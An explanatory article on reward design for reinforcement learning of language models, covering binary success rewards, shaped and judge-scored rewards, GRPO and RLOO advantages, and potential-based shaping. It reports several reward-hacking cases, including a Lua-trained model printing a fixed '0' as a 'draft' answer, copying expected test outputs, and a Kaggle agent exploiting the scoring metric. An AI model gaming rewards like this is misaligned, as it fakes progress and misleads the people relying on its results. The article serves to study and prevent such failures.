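# Binary success rewards and judged reasoning rewards in reinforcement learning

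## What are success rewards, shaped rewards and judged rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers have long used reinforcement learning for game-playing programs and robot controllers. More recently, it has become a standard way to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps of reasoning.

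The reward is a number, and whoever sets up the training decides what it depends on. The simplest choice is a success reward, which depends only on success. Designers can also reward signs of progress (shaped rewards) or reasoning that looks sound to a reader (judged rewards). A common recipe for language models gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, then adds a smaller amount for the quality of the reasoning, as scored by a second language model.

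### Attempts and updates

The policy is the system being trained, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a robot arm, the actions are motor commands. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The policy is the language model itself, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the situation it responds to is the prompt plus all the text so far. An attempt, also called a trajectory or a rollout, is one complete try from the prompt or starting position to the end.

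The policy works with probabilities, so it can produce different attempts at the same prompt, and training depends on this variation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the loop for language models. The model answers one prompt many times, an automatic checker marks each answer, and the optimizer changes the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more probable. These repeated answers, which no user sees, measure how well the model currently does on that prompt. The useful prompts are those with mixed results, because the optimizer can then make the successful answers more probable and the failed ones less probable.

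A reward gives much less information than a worked solution. The Gureckis Lab's teaching notes, *intro to rl*, compare it to a grade, which tells a student how well the exam went but not how to answer any question on it. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, endorses this limit, saying that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve but not how to achieve it. Rewards for good reasoning are in tension with that advice because they reward how a model reaches its answer.

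### One puzzle and its rewards

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle that researchers often use for experiments of this kind. The player gets a few whole numbers and has to combine them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to reach a target. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 12, 5, 4 and 3 with the target 25. One solution is 12 − 5 = 7, 4 × 7 = 28, 28 − 3 = 25.

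Solutions take some search to find but can be checked without judgement. The checking program in that paper confirms that every operation is arithmetically correct, that no input number appears more than once, and that the last result equals the target. (Other versions require every number to be used.) Any valid route passes, including 12 − 4 = 8, 8 − 3 = 5, 5 × 5 = 25, because the program doesn't compare the attempt with a stored answer.

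A program like this is a verifier, meaning a fixed procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeds. The success reward, S, is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it doesn't, and it is given once, at the end. Besides puzzles, verifiers can check mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model on both. For mathematics questions, a rule checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a set place such as a box. For programming problems, the verifier ran the code against test cases. A separate reward covered format, such as enclosing the reasoning in tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

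A shaped reward adds payments for apparent progress. For Countdown, *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) uses 1.0 for an expression that reaches the target with the given numbers and 0.1 for one that has the right numbers and the wrong value. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) the 0.1 goes to wrong answers in the proper format. Both payments are partial credit, meaning reward above zero for an attempt that failed. When it comes to evaluating the finished model, *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* drops the 0.1 and counts only full solutions. (One special kind, potential-based shaping, pays only for changes in a fixed score of the state and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. A flat 0.1 for the right numbers is not of that kind.)

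A process reward attaches to a single reasoning step or action. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tried this alongside rewards for the whole answer. A process reward model, trained to score steps, rated each step of a solution, and each token got credit for the ratings of its own step and all later ones. In the puzzle, 12 − 5 = 7 would get its own score before the attempt had reached 25 or missed it. Scoring a step this early is appealing but difficult. Both that subtraction and 12 − 3 = 9 are correct, but whether either is a good step depends on what the model can do with the result.

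The judged reasoning score, J, comes from a judge, which is a language model (or a vision-language model if the attempt involves images) that scores an attempt against instructions or a rubric. *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models* (Jamwal and Bhat, 2026), a Stanford course project, uses a judge on Countdown. Jamwal and Bhat first teach a small model to write its working as pairs of a question to itself and an answer. The judge reads the problem and the working, then gives each question and each answer a mark of −1, 0 or +1. A question gets −1 if it is trivial or redundant and +1 if it is purposeful and specific to the problem. An answer gets −1 for a computation error or a contradiction and +1 for a correct and insightful step that follows from what came before. J is the average of all the marks, so it lies between −1 and 1. Jamwal and Bhat call this a process reward because the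 judge looks at each pair, but the training algorithm receives only one number for the whole attempt.

Other judges use different scales. The judge in *The Imitation Game* (2026) sets the reward to the fraction of a reference solution's steps that the attempt completed correctly. An attempt that gets three of four steps right and then gets the answer wrong receives 0.75.

### Verifier and judge

A verifier can be wrong. A test suite can miss a bug, and an answer check can reject a correct answer in an odd format. But a verifier applies a rule somebody wrote down, so the same attempt gets the same verdict every time, and when the verdict is wrong a programmer can usually find the reason in the code. A judge is a trained model whose standard depends partly on its prompt and partly on millions or billions of parameters that nobody can interpret directly. Pan and colleagues mention two known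 biases of AI-generated feedback, a preference for the judge's own output and a sensitivity to the order in which answers appear. However, a judge can score qualities that nobody knows how to write a rule for, such as whether a line of reasoning is insightful.

Judges can also score outcomes. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, train a model to edit film trailers. For the task of adding sound and transitions, a judge alone scores the finished trailer, giving it a grade between 0 and 1. So the choice between rewarding the result and rewarding the reasoning is separate from the choice between a program and a model as the scorer. The recipe discussed here uses a program to score the result and a model to score the reasoning.

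### The composite reward

Written out, the recipe is

R = S + wJ

where R is the total reward for the attempt, S is 0 or 1, J is the judge's score and w is the judge weight. Many papers write λ for w. At w = 0 only success pays. Jamwal and Bhat trained with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, and their full formula also has small bonuses and penalties for format and length. The form is not peculiar to judges: *SmartThinker* (2026) describes most methods for shortening a model's reasoning as an accuracy reward plus λ times a reward for brevity.

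Here are four attempts at the puzzle with the numbers 12, 5, 4 and 3 and the target 25. The shaped column follows the 1.0 and 0.1 rule of *Beyond On-Policy Exploration*. The judge's scores are made up, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of w is 0.25.

| Attempt | S | Shaped reward | J | R = S + 0.25J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 − 5 = 7, 4 × 7 = 28, 28 − 3 = 25, clearly explained | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
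| B: 12 − 4 = 8, 8 − 3 = 5, 5 × 5 = 25, after a page of muddle | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| C: 5 × 4 = 20, 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 20 + 4 = 24, clearly explained | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| D: 5 × 5 = 25, with the single 5 used twice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attempts like C are the reason people use a judge. C is one short of the target and its working is better than B's, but S gives it the same reward as D, which broke the rules. The composite reward separates C from D and still leaves C well below B, by a margin that depends on w.

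The plain success reward has one property that the composite lacks. Suppose the policy solves a given puzzle with probability p. Then the average of S over many attempts is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

which is the success rate. In the table, two attempts of four succeed and the average of S is 0.5. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) notes a consequence for algorithms that train a second network to predict the reward: when rewards are 0 or 1, what that network estimates is the probability of a correct answer. A policy that raises its average S is solving more problems, at least by the verifier's standard, and there is no other way to raise it. The average of R is p plus w times the average of J. It can go up while p stands still, or even while p falls.

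### From reward to advantage

Training algorithms rarely use the raw reward. They usually use the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than a baseline. If attempts at a prompt usually earn 0.9, there is little reason to make another attempt that earns 0.9 more likely. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, and larger advantages in either direction produce larger changes. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) explains that subtracting a suitable baseline makes updates less noisy from batch to batch without changing their average direction.

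PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* points out that for language models this network is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a lot of memory and computation. Group methods avoid the second network by sampling several attempts at the same prompt and computing the baseline from their rewards.

One such method is REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, which Ahmadian and colleagues took from earlier work by Kool and others and applied to language models. Each attempt's baseline is the average reward of the *other* attempts in the group. For G attempts with total reward T, the advantage of attempt i is

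Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (T − Rᵢ) / (G − 1)

The other is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* made famous. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, m, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / s

This step is group normalisation. When the reward is for the whole attempt, every token in it gets the same advantage, whether the token is part of a good move or a bad one.

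Take the four attempts in the table with w = 0, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Under RLOO a success has the advantage 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, because one of the other three attempts succeeded. A failure has 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Under GRPO the mean is 1/2, and every reward lies 1/2 away from it, so s is 1/2 as well. The advantages are +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. (This takes s as the population standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick do. Zhao and colleagues use the sample version, which divides by G − 1 inside the square root and would give about ±0.87.)

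For this group, RLOO and GRPO differ only in scale. Bay and Yearick prove that subtracting the group mean always gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, here 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and a change of learning rate can offset this constant factor. It can't offset GRPO's division by s, because s varies from prompt to prompt. With one success in four, RLOO gives the success an advantage of 1 and each failure −1/3, while GRPO gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Relative to RLOO, GRPO therefore gives more weight to the lopsided group.

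In an all-fail group, where every attempt at a prompt fails, all the success rewards equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. With w above zero, the judge's scores make the rewards differ. If w is small, s is small too, and GRPO's division by s can cancel the effect of the small weight. Zhao and colleagues instead normalise the outcome scores and the judge's scores separately and then add them, so their weight λ multiplies an advantage instead of a reward.

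Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy edit the file that tests its answer, and counts an attempt as hacking if it passes the test but its expression is wrong.

The recipe R = S + wJ raises three questions. First, why do designers keep S at 0 or 1 when a graded score would carry more information? Second, what have people in robotics and game playing, who have added extra rewards for much longer, learned about doing it safely? Third, can the partial credit in wJ lead a policy to get better at earning the judge's marks while getting no better, or worse, at solving the problem?

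## Why is the success reward usually a plain yes or no?

Running a program against fifty tests produces fifty results, but a success reward of 0 or 1 records only whether the program passed all of them. This kind of reward is standard for tasks with checkable answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The four main arguments for discarding the rest of the information differ considerably in strength.

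### The reward and the reported score

People mostly judge a finished model by the share of problems it solves in one try, which papers call pass@1. That share is the average of S, so training on S raises the figure that developers later publish. A graded reward can rank models differently. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a model whose programs always pass 90% of the tests, but never all of them, averages 0.9 without solving any problem. A model that solves half its problems and passes no tests on the rest averages 0.5.

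This argument is sound but needs a small correction for GRPO, which gives extra weight to groups where most attempts succeed or most fail. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a 0/1 reward. With large groups, the update for each problem then follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. That function increases with p, so the policy can still improve its objective on any one problem only by succeeding more often. But the balance between problems changes, and training may lose more successes on one problem than it gains on another. The argument also assumes that developers evaluate the model with the same kind of verifier they used in training.

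### No halfway prize

If a failed attempt earns no reward, a model can earn reward only by solving the problem. Partial credit gives it another way to earn reward, which may be much easier than solving the problem.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, ran into this while training small language models to write in programming languages with little public code, such as Lua, Julia and Fortran. In the main runs, a program received 1 if its output was correct on every test and 0 otherwise. In a side experiment, they trained the same model, Qwen 3 4B, on contest problems in Lua and gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but printed the wrong output. This seems reasonable, since a program that runs is presumably closer to working than one that crashes.

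During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions. The researchers read the model's outputs and found that it often wrote that it was giving a "draft" answer, then produced a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The table gives the percentage of problems fully solved in one try.

| Reward in training | Lua benchmark | Held-out contest problems |
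|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| 1, 0.2 or 0 (run 1) | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| 1, 0.2 or 0 (run 2) | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The difference in benchmark scores may partly reflect variation between runs. Two other binary runs with the same group size and temperature, possibly on an earlier version of the training data, scored 19.87 and 21.58, so the better partial-credit run is within the range of the binary ones. The gap on the held-out problems is 9 to 11 points, but there are only 105 of them and a single binary run. The programs that print "0" are stronger evidence than either column because they show directly what behavior the extra 0.2 rewarded. Still, the untrained model solved about 11% of the benchmark, so the models trained with partial credit did learn a good deal of Lua.

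A little algebra explains why the drafts were attractive. Let b be the partial credit. Suppose a real try at the problem passes with probability p and crashes with probability c. It earns p + b(1 − p − c) on average, while the program that prints "0" earns b every time. The real try pays better only if

p > bc / (1 − b)

For b = 0.2, the right-hand side is c/4. If 40% of the policy's real programs for a problem crash, it has to solve that problem more than 10% of the time before trying earns more on average than printing "0". On a problem it almost never solves, any appreciable risk of crashing gives printing "0" the higher expected reward. Unfortunately, these are the problems on which designers most want to give partial credit. With b = 0, a real try has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

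Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples in the problem statement. The model was then very likely to copy the expected outputs into its program.

### Fixed rules and learned scorers

*DeepSeek-R1* made rule-based rewards popular for language models, and its developers explained their choice in 2025. They did not use neural reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, for the training on mathematics, code and logic. They had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. *DeepSeek-R1* applies these objections to models that score final answers as well as to models that score steps. The developers also left the reasoning itself unrewarded, because they hypothesized that human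 patterns of reasoning might limit what the model tried.

R1-Zero, the version trained only with rule-based rewards, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, so a learned scorer wasn't necessary. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared binary and learned rewards for programming by training Qwen3-8B with a binary test reward and, separately, with scores from a reward model of seven billion parameters. When the policy had one try per problem, the binary reward led to scores about 0.9 points higher on average across the benchmarks. When it had up to four tries with feedback, training with the reward model collapsed. This comparison covers one reward model in one domain, but the result agrees with what DeepSeek's developers had seen.

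R1 added an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight, so its reward was not strictly a yes or no. A wrong answer inside the right tags still earned partial credit. This is fairly harmless, because putting its reasoning in tags doesn't prevent a policy from solving the problem in the same attempt. And once every attempt has the tags, the format reward is the same for all of them and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

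For writing and other general requests, which cannot be scored by rules, the developers did use learned reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to limit its effect on the reasoning. The developers used its scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because they found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek has since changed how it scores tasks that are hard to verify. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, in effect a judge, in place of reward models that output only a number, and that the judge still needs evaluation data built around rubrics. According to Fireworks AI, which sells model training and hosting, DeepSeek first trains a specialist for each domain, using GRPO with that domain's own reward signals, and then distils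 the specialists into one model. The judge therefore scores the kinds of tasks for which R1 already relied on learned reward models, and its use doesn't suggest that DeepSeek has given up answer checks in mathematics.

A rule-based reward isn't necessarily binary. The 0.2 in the Lua experiment came from a rule, and the model still exploited it. A rule that scores only the final result can fail too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a model to write machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions, with the competition score as the reward. One task was to pick out the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment. The model's programs came to compute the evaluation measure directly and search the test input for the best-scoring phrase, without using machine learning. A programmer can fix such a flaw in a rule, but fixing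 one in a judge is harder.

### Setting prices on progress

A graded reward must assign a value to each kind of progress. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed values every test equally, which Wang and colleagues show is a poor choice because most tests in their training data are easy. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were each passed by over 80% of the untrained model's programs.

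Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests, which 90% of attempts pass, and 2 hard ones, which 10% pass. The average attempt passes (18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.82 of the tests. Program X passes all the easy tests and neither hard one, so it scores 0.90 and has an advantage of +0.08 (without GRPO's division). Program Y uses an algorithm that passes both hard tests, but a bug makes it fail six easy ones, so it scores 0.70 and has an advantage of −0.12. Training then makes Y less likely, even though its algorithm can handle the hard tests that most attempts fail.

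Their method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by a smoothed count of the tests of similar difficulty. Without the smoothing, an easy test here weighs 1/18 and a hard one 1/2. The average attempt and X now both score 1.0, while Y scores 12/18 + 1 = 1.67, so Y has a positive advantage and X has none. Another factor gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass. VeRPO then adds a second advantage for passing the whole suite, computed from a success reward that can shrink with each extra try.

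The results below are for Codeforces contest problems, with up to four tries each.

| Reward in training | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.61 |
| Fraction of tests passed, alone | 29.41 |
| Whole-suite success only, with VeRPO's other changes | 34.68 |
| Fraction of tests passed, plus whole-suite success | 35.75 |
| Reweighted tests, alone | 37.62 |
| Reweighted tests, plus whole-suite success (full VeRPO) | 40.44 |

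Partial credit accounts for nearly 6 of the 8.83 points in VeRPO's headline gain over standard GRPO. About 3 points come from its other changes, such as dropping the division by the standard deviation. On the other four benchmarks in this comparison, partial credit adds between 0.9 and 2.4 points. This is still a real improvement over a binary reward, and it needs only rule-based rewards. Using the plain fraction of tests passed as the only reward did worse than standard GRPO on three of the five benchmarks and slightly better on two.

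So the argument against assigning reward values to partial progress counts more against choosing those values carelessly than against assigning them at all. A binary reward also assigns a value to all progress short of success, which is zero.

The right reward sometimes depends on the subject. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) train models to answer questions with the help of a search engine and a calculator. Their usual reward is exact match, which is 1 if the answer agrees with the reference after minor tidying and 0 if not. They repeated the training of a 3-billion-parameter model with a graded reward, token-level F1, which measures word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "University of Texas at Austin", the answer "University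 of Texas" has shares of 1 and 3/5 and earns 0.75.

Kumar and colleagues evaluated both models by exact match on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The averages were almost the same, at 48.2 for the graded reward and 48.0 for the binary one. The graded reward, which scores word overlap, raised scores on factual questions, from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. But it lowered scores on school arithmetic and on questions about financial tables, where it gives half marks to a wrong answer such as "1,350 million" for "1,530 million".

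### Problems the policy never solves

The obvious drawback of a binary reward is that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every try fails. In Wang and colleagues' four-try runs, 60 to 70% of groups under the binary reward produced no update because their tries all failed or all succeeded. VeRPO kept that share below 25% for most of training.

How bad this is depends on p and on the number of attempts, G, because at least one attempt in a group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. A binary reward needs some successes, but they can be very rare. Before training, Qwen 3 4B solved the contest problems in Fortran 0.09% of the time. With the 32 attempts per problem that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used, about 3% of groups would contain a success if the successes were evenly spread. The reward stayed at zero for the first several steps, but after training the model solved about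 15% of a Fortran benchmark on which it had started near zero. Two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve on the contest problems, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

Sijwali and Saha (2026) address this problem in *SecureCodeRL*. They tested three open code models on contest problems and found that the best model passed all tests on 14.3% of the problems and the worst on 1.3%. About a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, often because they computed a value but never printed it. A binary reward gives such a program the same score as one that doesn't parse. Their functional reward instead gives 0.2 if the program parses, 0.4 if it runs without error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and from there up to 1 in proportion to the tests passed. The rest of the total reward comes from a security scanner's score.

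There is little evidence for this scheme. The evaluation used 20 problems per model. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, 60% of the programs parsed, up from 45%, and the model passed at least one test on one problem. In two other variants trained by reinforcement learning, the share of programs that parsed fell to 15% and 25%. No run used a binary reward for comparison. The reported average rewards, 0.40 and 0.41, are also lower than the stated formula allows if around half the programs parse and all pass the security scan.

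The larger worry is the relative size of the rewards. A program that only prints "0" gets at least 0.6 out of 1, three times what it got in the Lua experiment. A real attempt that crashes gets 0.4 less than that, and a full solution gets 0.4 more. Ignoring syntax errors and partly passed test suites, a real attempt has a higher expected reward only if the policy solves the problem more often than it crashes. A policy that needs this kind of help is unlikely to do so. Sijwali and Saha describe their work as a pilot and list a comparison with binary rewards among the next steps.

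Yang and colleagues instead give a program that produces no valid submission −10, plus 0.1 for each step it completes, such as loading the data or training a model. A valid submission gets its actual competition score, generally between −1 and 1. With five steps to complete, the best failure earns −9.5. If the scale is adjusted so that −10 becomes 0 and a valid score of 0 becomes 1, all the partial credit together is worth 0.05. A frozen copy of the original model inserts the print statements that record progress, because the policy could print "loaded data" without loading any if it wrote its own.

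In the three tasks they plot, average scores rose faster with this credit, and without it more runs failed to produce any valid submission. Even here the ordering isn't airtight. One of the twelve competitions scores entries by a loss with no upper limit, and the reward is the loss with its sign flipped. The same model, prompted without this training, had a loss of 11.48 there, which as a reward would be worse than failing outright. (Yang and colleagues had also picked tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 tries, so that training could make progress at all.)

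Robotics researchers can also train on failed attempts by using Hindsight Experience Replay, which relabels each one as a success at whatever it did reach.

### Lucky guesses and equal successes

A success reward gives full credit for a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad. Kumar and colleagues point out the same defect within a successful attempt, where a useless search gets as much credit as the search that found the answer.

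Their remedy leaves the reward at 0 or 1. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the chance of a correct final answer at each point where the model calls a tool or reads its output. Each segment of the attempt gets credit equal to the change in that estimate. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this averaged 48.0 over the five benchmarks, against 40.9 when they scored every segment by the final outcome. Much of the waste therefore came from how the algorithm spread the reward over the attempt. A lucky guess at the end still gets credit. If the critic puts the chance of success at 0.2 and the guess is right, the last segment gets +0.8. But over many attempts, about four in five such guesses are wrong and get −0.2 each, which cancels the gain, so lucky guesses add noise more than they teach the model to guess. However, "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the reward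 never favours admitting ignorance.

A binary reward also doesn't rank one success above another. The clear solution and the muddled one in the Countdown table both have S = 1. In practice, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. VeRPO ranks successes more neatly by discounting the reward for extra tries, so quick successes get more than slow ones and failures get nothing.

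### When a rule can safely pay for part of a solution

The best way to test a partial credit is to write the attempt that earns it with the least effort. If that attempt can be made without using the problem, such as by printing "0", the credit is unsafe unless it is very small compared with the reward for success. Passing a hard test case is much better evidence of progress because it usually requires a working algorithm. But on problems with yes-or-no answers, a program that always prints "YES" may pass half the tests, so the total reward should still include the success reward.

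The value of partial credit also depends on whether improving a partial answer tends to lead to a full one. A model that names the right university but not the campus has probably found the right document and needs to read one more line, so partial credit makes sense. It doesn't make sense for a financial figure with two digits swapped, which overlaps heavily with the right figure but is useless. The results of Kumar and colleagues roughly follow this pattern.

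The policy must not be able to fabricate the evidence, so Yang and colleagues use a frozen model for the logging. By the inequality above, the credit also has to be smaller when the policy's success rate is lower. On a problem with a success rate near zero, almost any credit available to a lazy attempt will be worth more than trying to solve the problem.

Countdown does badly on these tests. The 0.1 reward for using the right numbers goes to any expression that uses them, even an aimless one. Rewarding closeness to the target would be little better, since an expression that equals 24 may have nothing in common with any solution that equals 25. In such a puzzle, a promising failure differs from a hopeless one mostly in the working, which no simple rule can score.

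## When can extra rewards be added without changing the goal?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained program will hardly ever reach a distant goal by luck, so they also gave it partial credit for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. According to their own account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

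*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes another early case, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly.

It is still easy to add a reward that changes the goal. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one world, the policy has to find a key, open a door and walk to a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the policy learned to walk in circles. It solved the task about 5% of the time.

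In all three cases, the policy could leave a state and return to it with more total reward. The obvious fix is to subtract as much reward for moving away from the goal as the designer adds for moving towards it.

### Making round trips worthless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

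F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 by which many algorithms multiply a reward for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as γ¹⁰. Training aims for the highest discounted total.

The theorem is that adding a bonus derived from any potential leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Any other kind of bonus changes that set in at least one environment.

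As an example, a policy starts in the first cell of a four-cell corridor and can step forward or back. Reaching the fourth cell, the goal, ends the attempt with a success reward of 1. An attempt that hasn't reached it after 20 steps ends with a reward of 0. For now, the example has no discounting, so γ = 1.

One designer adds a reward of 0.5 for every step forward. Another assigns potentials of 0, 0.5 and 1 to the first three cells, and 0 to the goal. The second designer's formula also adds 0.5 for each of the first two steps forward, but it subtracts 0.5 for each step back and 1 for the last step, into the goal.

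| Attempt | Success reward only | With forward bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 3 steps | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Back and forth between the first two cells for 20 steps | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Back and forth 8 times, then to the goal on step 19 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 |

With the forward bonus, shuttling gets twice as much reward as solving the problem promptly, and in the highest-scoring attempt the agent wastes 16 steps before walking to the goal. The potential leaves every total the same as under the plain success reward.

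The γ in the formula keeps this true when rewards lose value with delay. At γ = 0.9, stepping into the second cell earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Stepping back on the next move loses 0.5, which is discounted to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the round trip earns nothing. If the formula left out γ, the step forward would earn 0.5 and each round trip would earn 0.05.

### Why the bonuses cancel

The proof that potentials are safe takes a few lines. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

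[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). The terms for all states between the first and the last cancel in this way, so the telescoping sum over T moves is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the attempt ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy doesn't choose its starting state, so the bonuses shift every policy's average total by the same amount and leave the whole ranking of policies unchanged. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore remains nearly optimal.

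*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with physics that gave the potential its name. The energy needed to carry a load up a hill against gravity depends only on where the path starts and ends.

Potentials can bring reward forward within an attempt, but because of the same cancellation, they can't make one failed attempt worth more in total than another from the same start. GRPO with whole-attempt rewards uses only the total, so at γ = 1 it gains nothing from them. Every attempt at a prompt receives the same extra −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean removes it. A group in which every attempt fails still gives no learning signal. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only algorithms that give credit to individual steps.

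### Bonuses without a potential

The other half of the theorem is easiest to see from a result that Jenner and colleagues prove for discounted tasks that continue forever. If all endless routes from the same state collect the same discounted bonus, then the bonus comes from a potential. So a bonus that doesn't come from a potential must give more to one route than to another from the same state. Suppose the difference is 0.3. We can then choose a task whose own reward is 0.1 higher for the route with the smaller bonus. That route is better without the bonus, but the other is better by 0.2 with it.

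This argument works only if we can freely choose the environment, including one where the policy can choose between the two routes. The original theorem applies when the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible. Jenner and colleagues show that the result still holds when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided that wherever a state can lead to two different states, there are separate actions that could lead to each.

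A designer who knows the environment well has more freedom. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment also has safe bonuses that don't have the potential form. In the corridor with no time limit, a small bonus b for each step forward is one example. From the third cell, the policy can finish for a return of 1 + b, or step back and forth forever for γb / (1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9, stepping back and forth earns more only if b is above about 0.27, so a bonus of 0.1 is safe. At γ = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02.

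That is roughly the size of the bonus that made the policy go in circles in the key-and-door world. A bonus can look negligible next to a success reward of 1 and still be too large, because the policy can collect it many times. The limit depends on the discount factor and on the shortest loop in the environment, which a designer may not know, but a reward based on a potential doesn't require calculating a limit.

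### Conditions on the potential

The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt can end. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, credit this condition to Grześ (2017). A designer might set the potential to zero at the goal but forget the other endings. Suppose the third cell of the corridor has a trapdoor that ends the attempt in failure, and the designer gives the trapdoor the same potential as the cell, which is 1. An attempt that ends there keeps the 0.5 + 0.5 it collected on the way, because the last step doesn't subtract it. Its total is 1, the same as for a success. If the designer doubles all the potentials, falling through the trapdoor earns 2 and reaching the goal still earns 1.

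So any partial credit given during an attempt has to be subtracted if the attempt fails. The 0.2 reward for Lua programs that ran but printed the wrong output was never subtracted, which broke this condition. A judge's score for a finished attempt breaks it in the same way.

A time limit is a milder case because it interrupts the attempt in an ordinary state, leaving the term γᵀΦ(s_T). Khabibullaev and Dandekar use a limit of 324 steps with γ = 0.99. Since γ³²⁴ is about 0.04, their leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential.

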